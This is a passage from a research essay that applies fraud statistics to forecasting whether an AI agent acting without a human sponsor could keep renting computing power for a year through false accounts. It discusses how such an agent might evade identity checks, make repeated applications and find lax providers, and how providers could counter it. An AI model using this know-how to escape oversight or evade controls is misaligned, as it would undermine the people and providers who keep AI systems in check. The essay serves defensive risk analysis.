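The logs include most blocked attempts but miss many successes, so 8.7% is probably too low. Suppose the forecaster judges that successes are logged at between a tenth and half the rate of failures. The apparent odds of success are 0.095. Dividing them by 0.1 gives true odds of 0.95, or a success rate of about 49%. Dividing by 0.5 gives a success rate of about 16%.

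If the agent must renew its access every month, its chance of keeping access for a whole year also depends on how many independent attempts it makes at each renewal. The middle column shows the true rate for comparison.

| Independent attempts per renewal | 16% success rate | 30% success rate | 49% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 5,500 |
| 5 | 0.15% | 11% | 65% |
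| 10 | 10% | 71% | 99% |
| 20 | 69% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With one attempt per renewal, the chance is below 0.02% across the whole range of success rates, but with ten attempts it could be anywhere from 10% to 99%.

In the ten-attempt row, where the recording ratio seems to matter most, an agent with a 16% success rate could make up the whole difference by making about 38 independent attempts instead of ten. A fivefold error in the recording ratio therefore has about the same effect as a fourfold error in the number of independent attempts. The forecaster knows much less about the number of attempts, which could be anywhere from one to several hundred.

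All of a month's attempts may also succeed or fail together, in which case the top row of the table applies no matter how many the agent makes. If the provider's controls instead block every attempt in a random 5% of months, ten attempts per renewal give a range of 7% to 54%.

The forecaster has to weight these possibilities to get a single number. Suppose the three success rates in the table are equally likely, and the agent makes ten attempts per renewal. The forecaster gives a 40% probability to independent attempts, 40% to the occasional blocked month and 20% to attempts that succeed or fail together. Averaged over the three success rates, the chances of an unbroken year in these cases are 60%, 34% and almost zero, so the forecast is about 37%. With weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, it would be 23%.

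The forecaster should average the chances of an unbroken year, not the success rates. Putting the average success rate of about 32% into the renewal formula gives 76% for independent attempts instead of 60%.

The provider could narrow the range by planting false accounts. If its ordinary checks found 20 of 100 planted accounts, and it knew it logged 90% of blocked attempts, the true success rate would probably be between 23% and 39%. The chance of an unbroken year with ten independent attempts per renewal would then be between 40% and 92%. But this test would not show whether attempts fail together.

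Testers would learn more by sending applications in batches of ten and counting the batches in which at least one succeeded, because this measures the chance of a renewal directly. If 97 of 100 batches succeeded, the chance of an unbroken year would be roughly 35% to 90%. If 970 of 1,000 did, the range would be 59% to 77%. The forecaster would no longer need the recording ratio or an assumption about independence within a batch. Testers would have to spread the batches over many months, because a test in a single week would miss any later change in the provider's rules.

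### How existing models use crime data

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) forecast AI-assisted crime in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They start with a baseline from records of crime from before criminals made much use of AI, then ask experts how much the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage would change if attackers had an AI that could complete certain test tasks.

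*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine security experts made estimates for one kind, ransomware attacks on small companies, and language models simulating experts made estimates for all nine kinds. The AI systems of the time increased the expected damage from seven of them.

The researchers acknowledge that their baseline data are selective. Attackers reveal little, and mostly about their successes, while victims can report only attacks they have detected. To address this, the researchers put confidence intervals around their estimates and have a security expert review each model. But wider intervals help only if they include the true value, and an interval of 5% to 15% around the provider's 8.7% would still miss the true rate of 30%.

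Selection matters less for the main question these models address, which is how much AI multiplies the damage. If AI doubles the success rate, the multiplier is still two even when the baseline estimate is half what it should be. For continuing access, the baseline matters too. With ten independent attempts per renewal, doubling the success rate per attempt from 5% to 10% raises the chance of keeping access all year from almost zero to 0.6%. Doubling it from 15% to 30% raises that chance from 7% to 71%.

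A model of expected damage also doesn't need to include whether attacks tend to fail together. If a hundred attacks each have a 10% chance of success, ten will succeed on average, whether the attacks are independent or all succeed or fail together. In one of the nine models, a criminal runs phishing campaigns that each reach hundreds or thousands of people. The researchers treat the shared preparation as certain to succeed and estimate the chance of success for each target. This is reasonable for estimating damage, but it doesn't provide a measure of dependence for forecasting an agent's success.

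The number of attempts remains uncertain even after researchers consult experts. In the ransomware study, the human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as attempts per attacker, than about probabilities. Part of the reason is that the number of attempts, unlike a probability, has no upper limit.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, with phishing as the example. These networks link the probabilities of different events and let analysts update them as evidence arrives. A network could account for dependence between applications by including a common cause, such as a new identity check that makes every application less likely to succeed. Analysts would still have to estimate how often such checks appear and how much they reduce success.

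Other work uses crime data to estimate the resources that crimes require or the damage they do. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis by Rodriguez and others of more than 12,000 incidents involving AI. The analysis identifies the steps that take up at least 10% of an attack's resources and estimates how much AI reduces the resources each step needs. Similar estimates for false applications would help a forecaster work out how many replacement accounts an agent has the resources to open. But the data came from Google's threat intelligence teams, so it excludes attacks those teams never learned about.

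GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* considers malware that spreads between computers by itself and destroys or encrypts data. It estimates that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. An agent that spread through hijacked computers would resemble a worm more than a fraudster. The two cases are useful evidence of how much damage a worm can do, but a success rate would also have to include the worms that soon stopped spreading.

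### How agents differ from human offenders

Most of these models concern people who use AI. An agent acting without a human sponsor would differ from a human fraudster in several ways, some of which would make it easier to keep access and others harder.

| Difference | Input it changes | Effect on continuing access |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Attempts per renewal | Easier |
| Cheaper labour | Cost of each attempt | Easier |
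| No genuine identity or body | Success rate per attempt | Harder |
| Copies that behave alike | Independence of attempts | Harder |
| No fear of prison | Willingness to keep trying | Slightly easier |
| Controls that adapt to agents | Success and closure rates | Harder over time |

An agent can work around the clock and run copies of itself, so it could probably make more attempts than a person. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, however, the number of attempts per human attacker was never the main source of the increase in risk. The language models used for the estimates generated two explanations, a greater risk of detection by the police and a lack of infrastructure. The risk of detection may not deter an agent, but the agent would still need infrastructure. A provider could also notice a surge of applications more easily.

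There is better evidence that AI reduces the labour needed for crime. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In another case that year, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. Neither case involved opening accounts under false names, so they don't show how much cheaper a false application would become. But if attempts cost £10 instead of £20 in the earlier example, each account would yield an average of 1.8 replacements instead of 0.9, and the agent's line of accounts could last indefinitely.

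Cheaper labour also helps human fraudsters. If they send more applications as well, providers may tighten their checks for everyone, including the agent.

An agent's success rate should be lower wherever firms check who their customers are, because it has no genuine identity. Rules on identity and money laundering assume that a human holds the account, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that buy and sell. It proposes that whoever deploys an agent should first pass an identity check and have their legal identity tied to the agent's. An agent with no sponsor would have nobody to pass that check. It also couldn't visit a branch, and it would need a convincing fake or a human accomplice to pass a video call.

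*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. The wallet lets the agent pay without a person's approval, but an administrator can still shut down the server that runs the agent.

Copies of one agent would probably fail together more often than a group of people would. An AI model's repeated attempts at the same task already tend to fail together. A provider that learned to recognise one copy's applications could reject every copy's applications. If the copies all used a model hosted by one company, that company could cut them all off at the same time.

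AI agents' lack of fear of prison probably matters less than it seems, because existing fraudsters already have little to fear. *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026), from Britain's National Crime Agency, finds that criminals still see fraud as low-risk. In England and Wales, charges amounted to 0.13% of the number of frauds estimated by the Crime Survey. Fear of prison may still deter many people from trying fraud, but those people are not in the fraud data. Lacking that fear would therefore affect how many agents attempt fraud more than how often an attempt succeeds.

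Firms will also change their controls if agents become common. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a firm establishes who operates an agent, who is legally responsible for it, what it may spend and how to revoke its authority. The firm would keep monitoring the agent after approving it. An agent with no legitimate operator should fail such a check, but if it pretended to be human, the firm would first have to recognise it as an agent.

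*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leaves out new defences because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Leaving them out may be right for a single attack, but a forecast of a year's access has to allow for defences changing over those twelve months. Suppose an agent makes ten independent attempts at each monthly renewal, and each attempt initially has a 30% chance of success. If better controls reduce that chance by a tenth each month, it falls to about 9% per attempt by the twelfth renewal. The agent's chance of keeping access all year is also about 9%, compared with 71% if the success rate per attempt had stayed at 30%.

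### Earning money or renting computers

AI safety researchers have debated online which step would be hardest for an agent that stole money and used it to rent computers. One argued that it would be hard to prevent the crime but relatively easy to stop the agent from paying for computing power. Others replied that suitable hardware is available from many sources around the world. One of them had just rented three powerful servers without an identity check.

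They also disagreed about labour. Some expected such agents to have large amounts of skilled labour, which no criminal group has had. The sceptic answered that the more labour an agent used, the easier it would be to detect and shut down. The debate was mostly about a future in which governments try hard to stop such agents, but fraud records describe providers' ordinary precautions. A server rented without a check is evidence that some providers are lax now, but not that they would stay lax during a crackdown.

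Which fraud data are relevant depends on how carefully companies that rent out computers check identities. If an agent can rent computers without an identity check, the success rate of false applications matters little, and the main question is whether the agent can get enough money. Statistics on cash-outs would then help estimate its income, though they are a poor guide to how long an account lasts. If providers check identities carefully, stolen money alone won't be enough, and the forecaster needs data on false accounts.

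When an agent must both get money and rent a machine with it, an error in estimating the harder step matters more. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of getting the money and, if it does, a 30% chance of renting the machine. Its overall chance of success is then 27%. Raising the first figure to 100% would increase the overall chance only to 30%, while doubling the second to 60% would increase it to 54%.

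### Statistics on AI-assisted fraud

A forecaster could avoid some of these adjustments by using data on frauds in which criminals already use AI. But Murray and colleagues note that little data exists on harm directly linked to AI, and the available figures have their own selection effects.

Victims named AI as a factor in 956 reports to Britain's Report Fraud service in 2025–26, up from 193 the year before, according to the City of London Police (2026). Losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The rise in reports could reflect changes in how often criminals used AI, how often victims recognised it or how often they reported the fraud.

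Suppose criminals used AI in 10,000 reported frauds each year. If victims recognised and mentioned it in 1.9% of cases in the first year and 9.6% in the second, the police would have received about the same 193 and 956 reports mentioning AI, without any increase in its use. If that percentage had instead doubled, the same counts would mean that AI use had risen to about two and a half times its first-year level.

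Publicity probably helps people recognise AI. One victim invested after seeing a video of a celebrity and only later found warnings suggesting that AI had generated it. More convincing fakes are harder to recognise, so the number of reports could fall as the technology improves. Victims can also be wrong about whether criminals used AI. Some believe that criminals cloned their voices to pass telephone banking checks, but they may have no way to confirm it.

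Police have acknowledged similar problems with other fraud figures. Reports of romance fraud rose by 29% in 2025, which police attributed partly to greater awareness and confidence among victims, according to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026). Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) attributes a 31% rise in investment fraud reports partly to when victims realise what has happened.

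The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* gives 22,364 such complaints out of 1,008,597, or 2.2%. In Britain, the 956 reports are about 0.3% of a year's direct reports to the national service. The American share is seven or eight times larger, possibly because American criminals use AI more, but the gap could also arise from differences in what the two services ask and which crimes they cover.

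The American complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. AI may have made those frauds more profitable. Or people who lost a lot of money may have looked more closely at what happened and been more likely to discover the use of AI.

The FBI said its AI figures could be too low. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that AI accounted for only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and infers that most victims can't recognise AI. That inference assumes that criminals used AI in most of the remaining cases, but the figures would be the same if they had used it in only a few.

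AI developers' threat reports have a different selection effect. Both cases that Jackson and colleagues recount came from investigations by Anthropic, which caught people misusing its models. A developer can describe such cases in more detail than a victim can, because it can see what the user asked the model to do. But it can't report misuse it didn't notice, and it generally can't see what people do with freely downloadable models on their own computers.

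These reports are especially poor evidence about how long access lasts. If a developer reports only the accounts it catches, and closes all of them, every reported case ends in lost access. A forecaster who treated those cases as a complete sample would conclude that nobody keeps access.

### Whether to use base rates at all

One could reasonably conclude that fraud base rates are too distorted to use. Without an assumption about what gets recorded, the provider's 8.7% is consistent with any true success rate. The forecast also depends on the number and independence of attempts, and there are hardly any data on either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* warns that a precise figure can also do harm, because experts who see a finished baseline may shift their own estimates toward it. For example, someone who would otherwise have guessed 40% might settle on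 15% after seeing 8.7%.

But a forecaster who ignores the statistics still forms an impression of fraud, usually from news stories, court cases and developers' reports. These sources are selective too, and a forecaster relying on memory can't easily say how much they favour successes over failures. With a base rate, the forecaster can state the assumed recording ratio, and anyone who disagrees can change it and recalculate. Experts could also write down their estimates before seeing the base rate, which would reduce its influence on them.

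This argument supports using base rates only with a stated correction, because the raw figure could easily be worse than an expert's guess.

Choosing a reference class is a harder problem. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes full escape by an AI system as still hypothetical, so no past case matches exactly. A forecaster has to choose among imperfect matches, and the choice can change the answer greatly. If an agent faced GAO's 95% initial approval rate at each of twelve renewals in a year, its chance of passing them all would be 54%. That chance would fall to 7% using the 80% rate at which merchants selling counterfeit goods resumed taking payments, and to about one in 1.3 million using the 31% of attempted British card fraud, by value, that got through.

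Each figure also measures something different, but the problem would remain even if they all measured the same thing. An agent applying for a cloud account belongs to the classes of invented customers, automated applicants and customers who pay on time, and these classes may have different success rates.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. An expert who relies on judgement must still decide which of the agent's features to take into account. Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A forecaster can then say how likely success is given that the applicant is an invented customer, and how likely it is given that the application is automated, without claiming that either is the agent's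 one true probability. The forecaster should state the reference class with the estimate and show how much the result changes under other reasonable classes.

More data can help when somebody makes many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can then greatly reduce the problem, although they can't solve it for a single case. If two reference classes give different predictions for thousands of applications, the outcomes can show which predictions are less accurate. A cloud provider that followed thousands of planted accounts could make this comparison, but a forecaster considering the first agent to attempt a year without a sponsor would have only one outcome to check.
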